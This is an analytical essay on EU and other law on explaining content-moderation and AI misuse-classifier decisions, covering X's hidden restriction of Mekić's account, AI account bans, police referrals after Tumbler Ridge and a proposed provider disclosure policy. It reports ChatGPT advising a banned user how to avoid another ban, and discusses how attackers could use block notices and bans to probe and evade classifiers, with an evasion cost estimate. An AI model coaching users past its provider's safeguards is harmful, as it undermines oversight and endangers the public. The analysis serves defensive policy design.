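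Some changes to an AI request do remove the harm. A user who asks how to detect an exploit instead of asking for a working one will get an answer that is less useful for an attack. Someone who only adds the word "defensive" to the original request could still use the answer to break into a computer. A provider can explain a trigger fairly safely if users can avoid it only by asking for something less dangerous, but explaining one they can avoid by changing a few words helps attackers without making their requests any safer.

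## European duties to give reasons, and the hidden restriction of an account on X

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) generally requires online platforms in the European Union to explain a restriction to the user it affects, even if that user may be trying to get round the rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also lets people see the data a company holds about them and, for some automated decisions, obtain an explanation. Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal scholar, used both laws against X, formerly Twitter, after the platform hid his account without telling him. X argued that disclosing its records would help people evade its systems, and an appeal court tested that argument item by item.

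### What a platform must tell a restricted user

Article 17 of the Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. These services must give "clear and specific" reasons when they remove or demote content, stop payments or suspend an account because they consider the content illegal or against their terms. Demotion is a platform's form of silent degradation, because the post stays online but few people see it.

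The Amsterdam District Court (2024) quoted the required contents in its ruling on Mekić's case. The right-hand column below is an invented example of what X could have written to him.

| Required information | What X could have told Mekić |
|---|---|
| The restriction, where it applies and for how long | "Your account will not appear in search results anywhere until we have reviewed it." |
| The facts behind the decision | "The reason is your post of 11 October." |
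| Whether software found the content or made the decision | "An automated system found the post and restricted your account." |
| The law or rule involved, and why the content breaks it | "The post appears to break our rules on child sexual exploitation because of how it refers to abuse material." |
| How to challenge the decision | "You can complain to us, go to an outside dispute body or sue." |

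The reasons must be as precise as reasonably possible and must allow the user to use these remedies effectively. X would have had to identify the post, but would not have had to disclose a score or a threshold. OpenAI gave less information than this to the user who appealed against a cyber abuse warning.

Article 20 lets users complain to the platform itself, and Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Both articles apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that also spread users' content to the public.

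### The exception for bulk commercial deception

Article 17 of the DSA does not require platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict deceptive high-volume commercial content or act on an official order to remove illegal content. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, points out that the article has no other general exception, even where an explanation would be costly or would help someone evade moderation.

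Lawmakers thus withheld explanations from one kind of adversary, the bulk spammer, who can apply a single explanation to thousands of later messages and has little legitimate interest in any one of them. Other adversaries still get explanations. Techdirt, a technology blog, calls it ridiculous that sites have to explain themselves to trolls, and warns that the law may effectively ban hidden action against malicious users.

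The exception may cover many moderation actions despite its narrow wording. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025), in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion on Mekić's case, cite X's figures for the Netherlands from October 2024 to March 2025. X took 4,532,028 moderation actions under its terms of service and only 1,506 on legal grounds. About 97% of the actions under its terms concerned "platform manipulation and spam". Some of these would still require reasons because the content is not commercial, as with a network of fake political accounts.

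An attacker who wants help with malware would not fit the exception either, since they advertise nothing and may send only a few requests. The exception also depends on the platform's judgement of what counts as spam, so a shop wrongly flagged as a spammer gets no reasons and may never discover the mistake.

### How X hid the account

On 11 October 2023 Mekić posted a link to a news article about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection system flagged the post, and X restricted his whole account. His name no longer came up as a suggestion, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who did not follow him stopped seeing them in their timelines. Mekić could still use the account's main functions, and he learned of the restriction two days later only because other users told him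 they could not find him.

Mekić wrote to X and received an automated reply saying that a specialist might get back to him "in select cases". X said it had sent a fuller message in November, but could not prove that it had arrived. That message described in general terms how X limits the reach of posts that may be associated with child exploitation, and mentioned safeguards meant to spare journalists and researchers. In January 2024, after Mekić had sued, X's lawyers identified the post. They said X had reviewed the post, found no violation and lifted the restriction.

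Mekić represented himself in a European small claims procedure. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached Article 17. X argued that it had restricted an account and not a specific post, but the court held that hiding an account also hides every post on it. X also argued that explaining itself would be disproportionate, given the number of posts on its platform. The court replied that X had not substantiated this and that the Act requires more of large platforms.

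Mekić gained little from winning on Article 17. The court refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully, because by then he knew the reason and had claimed no harm from the breach, and it declined to order a new statement of reasons. It awarded him $1.87 for breach of contract, the part of his subscription fee that covered the restriction period, and ordered X to give him a working point of contact. Under this ruling, a platform that explains itself only to users who sue would lose almost nothing.

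Data protection law can cost a platform more. A Belgian court awarded Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, €27,279 because Meta had wrongly restricted the visibility of his content without telling him. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found that Meta had not disclosed its use of automated decisions, the logic behind them or their likely consequences.

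### X's secrecy argument on appeal

Mekić brought a second case, under the GDPR. The regulation gives people the right to obtain a copy of their personal data without saying why they want it. Irion and colleagues explain that this data includes not only what the person supplied but also assessments that a company has recorded about them, the results of algorithms, and log files.

In July 2024 the district court ordered X to explain the automated decision and to disclose Mekić's "reputation scores", the labels on his account and his entries in Guano, an internal system that records moderation actions. X faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. It offered some of the information if Mekić signed a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that the court later upheld the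 penalties because X could have complied but chose not to.

X eventually released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and appealed. It said the full notes would reveal trade secrets about its moderation, spam filters and advertising. At a hearing in September 2025 it added that attackers could request their own notes, compare them with their posts and work out what the system detects. This would be a slow query attack, with each post as a query and each note as a detailed answer.

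Irion and colleagues thought the danger was small. They argued that Guano records the system's decisions but not how it reached them, and that old notes lose their value as detection methods change. X can also ask for proof of identity if it doubts who is making a request, which would deter many attackers. They added that nobody would be surprised to learn that X watches for the word in Mekić's post, and that attackers can already check whether their posts show up in search. The search argument is weaker, because a search reveals only whether X has hidden something, while a label can also reveal which kind of rule X applied. They accepted that the risk grows when someone asks for more detail about how a decision was made.

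The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes itself and ruled in April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) summarises its findings.

| Information in the notes | May X withhold it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels, such as "not suitable for work" | No | X described only a general risk of evasion |
| Advertising labels | No | They showed a level of reliability, not the system's logic |
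| Spam filter labels | No | They were few and partly outdated, and X showed no concrete risk |
| Account security data | No | Mekić already knew much the same |
| Technical data | No | X gave only general objections |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes, but it must give the day | Bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X reacts |
| Employees' names | Yes | They are other people's data, and Mekić did not want them |

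The court let X withhold the exact times because X could explain who would misuse them and how. Attackers had similarly learned secrets from encrypted connections by timing a server's replies. The court still required X to give the day, because that was enough for Mekić's purposes.

The ruling concerned an innocent user with one known mistaken flag. Irion and colleagues acknowledge that a court might let X withhold more from someone with a long record of violations. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament that the court had applied existing law to particular facts, but that its ruling shows companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. The ruling is enforceable immediately, so X could not delay compliance by appealing again.

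### The right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a separate right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about someone who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the company must explain how it reached the result, in terms a layperson can understand and in enough detail for them to contest it. A general description of the algorithm is not enough, but the company does not have to disclose the mathematical formula.

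The court suggested that a company might do this by telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A credit applicant, for example, might learn that a higher income would have been enough. If a misuse classifier's decisions were explained in the same way, an attacker could learn what to reword. Such an explanation would therefore reveal more about the trigger than a statement of reasons under Article 17 has to.

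If a company thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot decide the outcome in advance for all cases. British banks similarly show the Financial Ombudsman Service evidence that the customer may not see.

Courts have often found that a company can give a useful explanation while keeping its formula secret. According to Irion and colleagues, Austria's highest administrative court held in August 2025 that a company explaining how it processed someone's data need not reveal its scoring formula. They also cite an earlier Amsterdam appeal ruling, in a case involving Uber, that the trade secret limit on copies of data does not apply to the right to an explanation. Companies can still restrict that right on other grounds, but only where the restriction is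 necessary and proportionate.

### Reversals, and the missing evidence on evasion

Platforms make many mistakes that users can correct once they know about them. In February 2026 the European Commission reported that users had submitted 165 million appeals to platforms over two years, and that 30% had succeeded. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) reports about 50 million reversed decisions. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of them.

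Like the ombudsman's figures for bank closures, these percentages are not error rates. They also leave out people who never learned of a restriction. Mekić might have been one of them if other users had not alerted him.

Outside review has practical limits too. The dispute body Appeals Centre Europe received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, but only about half fell within its remit, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of cases about suspended accounts, platforms could not or would not supply the content it needed to review their decisions, which makes the right to outside review much less useful to suspended users.

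None of these figures shows whether giving reasons increased evasion. Leerssen raised that concern in earlier work, but in the 2024 article considers it mostly theoretical for now because the major platforms seriously neglect Article 17. That neglect also makes Europe's experience a poor test, since attackers have had little to learn from if few users receive specific reasons. X had a strong incentive to show the Court of Appeal that its records would help attackers, but persuaded the court only about the exact times. However, the court was judging one user's file, and a platform may find it hard to trace an attacker's success to an explanation.

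### Which duties reach AI chatbots

These laws reach AI chatbots unevenly, and several questions were still open in late 2026.

| Duty | Position for AI chatbots |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks of the service as a whole | Applies to ChatGPT by January 2027, but how far it covers the chat function is unsettled |
| Give reasons for banning an account | Plausible where the chatbot counts as a hosting service, but unsettled |
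| Give reasons for blocking a prompt | Doubtful |
| Provide a copy of the user's data, including flags | Applies, with exceptions |
| Explain an automated decision | Applies only if the decision is fully automated and has serious effects |

In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, a decision of 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce risks to matters such as public security and fundamental rights. The designation does not in itself entitle a user to reasons for a particular block, because Article 17 covers hosting services and a search engine is not necessarily one.

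Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function in the EU are only part of its user base. They argue that the chat function, which does not always search the web, may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The Commission can also investigate such systems, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Regulators might therefore examine whether OpenAI's classifiers block too many legitimate requests, even if no individual user receives an explanation.

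Article 17 applies more clearly to account bans than to blocked prompts. It expressly covers suspending an account over content the user provided, and a chatbot that saves conversations and lets users share them looks at least partly like a hosting service. Blocking a prompt withholds the model's answer but leaves the user's text in place. Article 17 would probably not have prohibited the original hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, because the safeguard weakened answers without restricting anything the user had stored.

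OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes the ordinary chat interface among the services it covers, counts warnings to users as a kind of suspension, and says users can challenge "certain" decisions through the Act's complaint procedure. Yet OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users and give reasons, though Article 17 requires this wherever it applies. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the Act. Its overview describes the company's misuse classifiers but does not specify whether their blocks are among those aspects.

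The GDPR is a firmer basis for a user's request because it applies whether or not a chatbot is a platform. A European user can ask an AI provider for the flags and labels linked to their account, and the provider would need concrete reasons to withhold them. The right to an explanation is less certain because it covers only fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. A single blocked prompt will rarely be serious enough, though losing an account they need for work might be. If an employee genuinely reviews the ban, the decision may no longer count as fully automated.

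Courts also disagree about whether calculating a score counts as a decision. Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) reports that a court in Stuttgart treated a credit score as profiling and not as an automated decision. That distinction would matter less for a misuse classifier that automatically blocks a request when its score passes a threshold, because no other company or person decides what to do with the score.

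An attacker could also use access requests to learn about a classifier, but the GDPR normally gives companies a month to reply, whereas an attacker who submits a prompt learns within seconds if it is blocked. In March 2026 the EU Court of Justice held that even a person's first access request can be "excessive", according to Kellerhals Carrard's *Excessive Access Request Under Art. 12(5) GDPR* (2026). A provider might invoke this ruling against someone who opens accounts only to collect the flags placed on them, but it would need evidence of that purpose.

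## AI accounts that are banned or reported to the police

When an AI provider combines the flags on one account over time, its work starts to resemble a bank's monitoring of customers. In both cases, software raises alerts, an employee reads them, and the company may close the account, report the customer to the authorities, or both. Tipping-off laws protect the secrecy of a bank's report, but there is much less law to guide or check an AI company that reports a user to the police.

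### From flags to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles accounts that may have broken its rules. When classifiers, blocklists or other automated systems flag a conversation or an account, a trained employee reads the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns over time, since a message that seems harmless alone may be worrying as part of a series. The employee can dismiss the flag, ask for a closer review or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately and may also ban the person's other accounts. A small number of cases are investigated further using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

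This threshold is far higher than the one for British banks, which must report any suspicion of money laundering that is more than fanciful. Most people OpenAI bans for violent content have therefore probably not been reported to anyone.

The procedure also depends on people having time to read the messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

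Anthropic bans accounts for repeated violations of its usage policy, for breaches of its terms of service and for signing up from an unsupported location, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. It also sends warnings, which for a company using Claude through the API depend on the level of violations across the whole account, so violations by a few of the company's customers could lead to a warning. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on hacking, fraud and other serious cases, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to Anthropic.

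In its general terms of service, as revised in May 2024, Google promises to give users notice and a reason before a suspension when reasonably possible, unless doing so would compromise an investigation. This exception works like a private tipping-off rule, and Google decides when it applies.

### What a banned user learns

OpenAI says a ban makes clear to users that they "have crossed a line", but users may still not know why they were banned. One subscriber, in the forum thread *Pro 5x account deactivated on 2026/06/26*, describes a notice that referred to abuse and policy violations but gave no specific explanation. The subscriber says OpenAI then wrongly rejected an appeal for being more than 180 days late. OpenAI's version of events is missing, as it was from the developer's complaint about a cyber abuse warning.

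Users banned by Anthropic can still log in to reach an appeal form, and they can export their data from the same screen. A user who rereads their exported prompts may work out what went wrong without Anthropic revealing anything about its classifiers. But Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, and on its help page it promises neither a reason for the ban nor a deadline for answering the appeal.

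### Bans, appeals and reversals

The latest edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers January to June 2026. The earlier rows in the table come from the report as it stood in January 2026 and from the 2025 edition.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
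| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not break down the bans by reason, so the total includes both people who wanted help with a weapon and people who signed up from an unsupported country. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no totals for bans or appeals, although the company files separate figures for the European Union.

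Only 3.5% of banned users appealed, so the 10.6% of appeals that succeeded may differ from the share of all bans that were mistaken. If the only mistaken bans were the ones overturned on appeal, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes. If the bans that users didn't appeal were wrong as often as the ones they did, it made about 1.2 million. Neither assumption is likely. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, which would make the true rate lower than 10.6%. But an innocent user may move to a competitor instead of appealing, and Anthropic decides the appeals itself and may reject some good ones, which would make the true rate higher. Some appeals filed in one period may also end in the next.

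Companies can also correct mistakes without an appeal. On 5 July 2026 OpenAI suspended many accounts at once. According to a support reply in the forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, the company reported the affected accounts as resolved in its status updates, and anyone still locked out probably needed an individual review. A bulk repair could fix thousands of wrongful suspensions without adding to the number of successful appeals.

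Such percentages can vary widely depending on which cases are counted. Appeals Centre Europe, which rules on social media disputes, has three figures that could each be accurately quoted as the rate at which it overturned platforms. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) shows that it decided 88% of its cases against the platforms, but most of those were default decisions, made because the platform had not supplied the content. When it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases. For suspended accounts the figure was 35%, but that is based on fewer than 150 decisions out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

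Appeals also reveal only one kind of error. A dangerous person whom the company failed to report has no reason to complain.

### Tumbler Ridge

DW reported that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school and died by suicide. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

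OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its systems had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", and the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Employees discussed whether to do so, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

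After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI also discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for spotting banned users who return had missed it.

The classifier worked in this case. It flagged the account, and a person reviewed it. The weak points were the threshold for calling the police and the detection of returning users, and neither depends much on how detailed ban notices are. Nobody can know whether a police visit in summer 2025 would have prevented the attack.

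In September 2026 the American journalist Mark Follman revealed some of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the chatbot had given tips on avoiding another ban. Follman's *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) quotes the chatbot's advice: "You can still be twisted", but "Just be clever about it." A provider gains little by keeping its triggers out of a ban notice if users can get advice on avoiding them from its own model.

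Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The province has since sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The federal government said Follman's findings raised "serious questions" about the company (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

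### More referrals, and little information about them

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting the police. A threat no longer has to include a target, a method and a time for the company to treat it as serious, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which OpenAI's automated systems flag possible violence.

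On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not give an earlier figure for comparison, the countries involved or the number of arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these details or the number of accounts it bans.

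Two cases illustrate what a referral can lead to. A Florida man who had told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and had recorded where she went, received eight years' probation (Asia Business Daily, *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*). In Brazil, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer and accused him of planning to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support (Correio Braziliense, 2026). OpenAI had told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry.

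The Brazilian spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, or whether he was answering its questions or playing out a story. A banned user can appeal to the company, but a user it has reported may first hear of the report from the police, when it is too late to correct it.

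Lower thresholds will produce more such arrests, some of them mistaken. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in a million of 500 million users, the police would visit 500 innocent people. If 50 users were planning an attack and OpenAI reported 40 of them, about 7% of its reports would be correct. These numbers are invented, but they show why OpenAI should publish the outcomes of its referrals as well as the number it made.

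### Duties to report

OpenAI's promises to Canada are voluntary, and the company could raise its reporting threshold again. Some laws require reports, but they cover other matters or may not apply to chatbots.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This duty is similar to a bank's and does not require imminent danger. But it is unsettled whether Article 18 applies to chatbots, as it is for the Act's duty to give reasons. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents involving their models. It concerns catastrophic harm and loss of control, and does not cover a user who threatens a neighbour.

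The clearest American reporting duty is in section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, which requires online providers to report apparent child abuse material once they know about it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit organisation that passes them to the police. Providers do not have to search for the material, but they risk large fines if they knowingly fail to report it. Section 2258B protects them from most lawsuits over their reports.

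OpenAI made 126,597 reports under this system in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter. That quarterly average is about 300 times the number of violence referrals it made in the third quarter. Anthropic made 15,079 reports. It found 84% of these by hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, and 2,018 with a classifier that looks for new material.

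Congress could apply the recipient and legal protection used for reports of child abuse images to threats of violence, but the reports would be less accurate. Possessing an abuse image is a crime, and a digital fingerprint makes identifying a known image almost certain. A violent conversation is usually legal, so a reviewer has to predict what the person will do, and novelists, frightened people and angry people write similar things. A broad duty to report, backed by heavy fines, would also encourage companies to report whenever they are in doubt, as it has encouraged banks to do.

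### May the company tell the user?

Britain's and Australia's tipping-off offences cover money laundering reports by regulated businesses, so they do not apply to an AI company that reports a threat of violence. American law has no equivalent for voluntary referrals. Section 2258A neither requires a provider to tell the user about a child abuse report nor makes it an offence to do so, although someone who deliberately warned a suspect could be charged with obstructing justice. A court can also order a provider to keep a government demand for data secret.

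Canadian law sometimes forbids a company to tell people it has reported them and sometimes requires it to. The 2011 law on reporting online child abuse material forbids a provider to disclose that it has made a report if this could prejudice an investigation. The federal privacy act, PIPEDA, lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but section 7(3)(e) then requires it to inform the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. Under a literal reading, a company that used this provision to report a would-be attacker would have to notify the attacker. The company can avoid this by relying on section 7(3)(d), which allows disclosure to a government institution about an imminent crime without requiring notice.

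In the European Union, a chatbot company covered by the Digital Services Act would have to give reasons for banning an account, but it would not have to say that it had reported the account to the police. It could identify the conversation that broke its rules without mentioning the report, just as an American bank can discuss a payment without revealing that it reported it.

### What AI companies lack

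The table compares a British bank's suspicion reports with two kinds of report that AI companies make in the United States.

| | Bank: suspected money laundering | AI company: child abuse material | AI company: threat of violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold? | Parliament and the courts | Congress | The company |
| Who receives the report? | The National Crime Agency | NCMEC | Whichever authority the company chooses |
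| Does the law protect good-faith reports? | Yes | Yes, from most lawsuits | Partly |
| Who supervises the reporting? | The FCA | No dedicated inspector, though fines apply | Nobody |
| Is it an offence to tell the user? | Yes, if this is likely to harm an investigation | No specific offence | No specific offence |

Companies that report threats are only partly protected because the protection comes from the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law written for services such as email. The act lets a provider give the government a customer's messages if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires the disclosure. OpenAI (2025) applies almost the same test when police ask for data without a court order. It is less clear whether the act covers conversations with a chatbot, and it gives little protection to a company that reports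 a user who seems dangerous but not imminently so.

The lack of a supervisor matters more for disclosure. A bank that refuses to tell a customer about a report still has to satisfy the FCA, and it must show the ombudsman its evidence if the customer complains about a closed account. OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about Tumbler Ridge, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The company is entitled to do that, but until someone outside it can routinely inspect its referrals, keeping them secret from users means that nobody independent checks them, and users have less protection than banks' customers do.

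### Whether a ban warns the suspect

Banned users know that the company has noticed them. How much they can infer about a police report depends on how many other users the company bans without reporting them. Suppose OpenAI banned 20,000 accounts for violence in a quarter and reported 200 of them. A banned user who knew those figures would put the chance of having been reported at 1%. If OpenAI banned only the 200 accounts it reported, every ban would be a tip-off. A company can therefore keep its police reports secret without hiding its bans, provided it bans many people it does not report and sends every banned user the same notice.

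The ban can still damage an investigation. The person may destroy evidence elsewhere, or move to another account or another company's chatbot, where nobody knows their history. Anthropic allows every banned user to delete their account, so it would need to preserve a copy of anything the police might want. But if the account stays open, the chatbot keeps talking to someone who may be planning a murder. British banks can hold a suspicious payment while they wait for the National Crime Agency's answer. OpenAI's policy of cutting off access immediately leaves little room for a similar pause, although the police might sometimes prefer one.

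The hardest cases fall just below the threshold for referral to the police. The company bans the user without telling the police, and the user knows to be more careful next time. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was in this position from June 2025. Explaining the ban in more detail would have made little difference, because someone who has written at length about violence can guess the reason.

OpenAI is now adding milder signals than a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). An interruption might make an angry person stop and think, but it might also teach a determined person to disguise the subject. OpenAI has not published evidence on which happens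 more often.

Organised groups can learn more from bans than individuals can, because they can keep operating after losing accounts. Anthropic's September report describes suspected Russian spies whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware, then rebuilt it until none did. A group with such a system could use each ban in the same way, as feedback on what gets an account banned. Anthropic still published the nickname of one of the operators and the names of their tools, so the group must know that the company was watching. By then Anthropic had already disrupted the operation, and it wanted other companies to recognise the same methods.

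## A disclosure policy for an AI provider, worked through

Suppose an AI provider sells a chatbot to the public and API access to developers, runs misuse classifiers on both, and has to decide what to tell the people it flags. One rule for everyone would work badly because a probably harmless request, a question about altering a virus, and an account that may interest the police carry different risks, so the provider decides separately for each.

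| | Ordinary block | Serious biology or cybersecurity flag | Account under investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user learns | That a classifier acted, the category, and which model answered instead | The same, plus the credential that would open the subject | Nothing during the investigation; after a ban, the rule and the conversations concerned |
| When | At once | At once | When the ban takes effect |
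| Channel | The conversation or the programming interface | The same, plus a message to the account's owner | Email to the account's owner |
| Who reviews an appeal | A trained employee | A specialist in the subject | A separate team, then an outside reviewer |
| What stays secret | Score, threshold, triggering passage | The same, plus how earlier requests counted | The investigation, any police report, detection methods |

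The provider also publishes its written rules, its classifiers' error rates, and how many accounts it bans and restores. It never passes off a weakened answer as a normal one.

### An ordinary block

A user asks for a letter in the style of a bank, and the fraud classifier stops the request. The user immediately sees a notice: "Our fraud filter stopped this answer. We have not found that you broke our rules." If a less capable model can safely answer, the provider uses that model and tells the user which one it is, as Anthropic now does for Fable 5. The notice also states whether the flag counts towards a limit on the account. Developers receive the same information and must at least tell their own users that a filter acted and how to appeal.

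The provider suggests a rewording only if following the suggestion would make the request less dangerous.

An employee reviews every appeal and tells the user the result. The workload is manageable because few users will appeal. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the provider sent 50,945 notices. If 1% of them led to an appeal, and each appeal took five minutes to review, the reviews would take about 42 hours. A successful appeal removes the flag from the account and gives the provider an example for retraining the classifier.

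### A serious biology or cybersecurity flag

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who wants to help a virus escape the immune system and has split the question of how to do this into innocent-looking parts. The wording is the same, so a classifier given only the text cannot tell the two people apart.

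Wybitul proposes sorting answers into risk categories, publishing the credentials that each category requires, and naming the missing credential in the refusal. The provider adopts this for its most dangerous subjects. Its notice might read: "This answer is available to members of recognised research institutions. You can apply here." A credential is much harder for an attacker to obtain than a new wording, and naming it may be the only disclosure that helps a real researcher. Wybitul has not tested the proposal and concedes that it would reduce privacy, create unequal access and cause friction through false positives.

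The provider also uses a second channel, as card issuers do, by sending the text of the request to the owner's registered address. An attacker learns nothing new from this, since whoever typed the request already knows it failed.

An appeal goes to a biologist or security specialist who can see the score and the user's earlier requests. If the flag stands, the specialist tells the user which written rule applied, but not how the earlier requests affected the decision.

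### An account under investigation

While employees investigate an account, its requests pass through the same classifiers and produce the same notices as anyone else's. Support staff tell any user who asks about an investigation that they do not discuss investigations. The investigation must end within 30 days unless a senior employee outside the team extends it. If it clears the user, the provider removes the flags without sending a notice, because a guilty user cleared by mistake would learn from it that their cover story had worked.

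If the provider bans a user, it emails them the rule they broke and the dates of the conversations that broke it. The email is the same whether or not the provider has told the police. The provider leaves out the dates only if the police or a court gives a specific reason. It reviews that decision every 90 days to avoid staying silent after the danger has passed, as HSBC did in Jayesh Shah's case.

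A banned user can appeal to employees who took no part in the decision, and then to an outside reviewer who sees all the evidence, including any police report. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints against banks in a similar way. The AI provider would have to appoint and pay for the reviewer itself, and promise in advance to accept the rulings.

Where a law such as the Digital Services Act requires more than this policy does, the provider follows the law.

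### What probing costs an attacker

An attacker can learn from any of these notices that a request failed, so the policy is safe only if learning from failures is expensive. Suppose an attacker needs 10,000 flagged queries to find a reliable way past a classifier, the provider bans an account after 20 flags, and a new account costs $50.

accounts needed: 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500

cost: 500 × $50 = $25,000

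Charging 2 cents per refusal would add only $200. But if each account required a verified identity, and each identity cost the attacker $1,000, the cost would rise to $500,000. The prices and the number of queries are assumptions. An attacker who needed only 1,000 flagged queries would pay a tenth as much.

The calculation helps show which details the provider should withhold. For the small models that Tramèr and colleagues copied, numerical scores cut the number of queries by a factor of about 50. A similar reduction here would leave 200 flagged queries, which would take ten accounts and cost $500. A broad category such as "cybersecurity" helps an attacker much less. Even if it cut queries by 10%, the attack would still cost $22,500.

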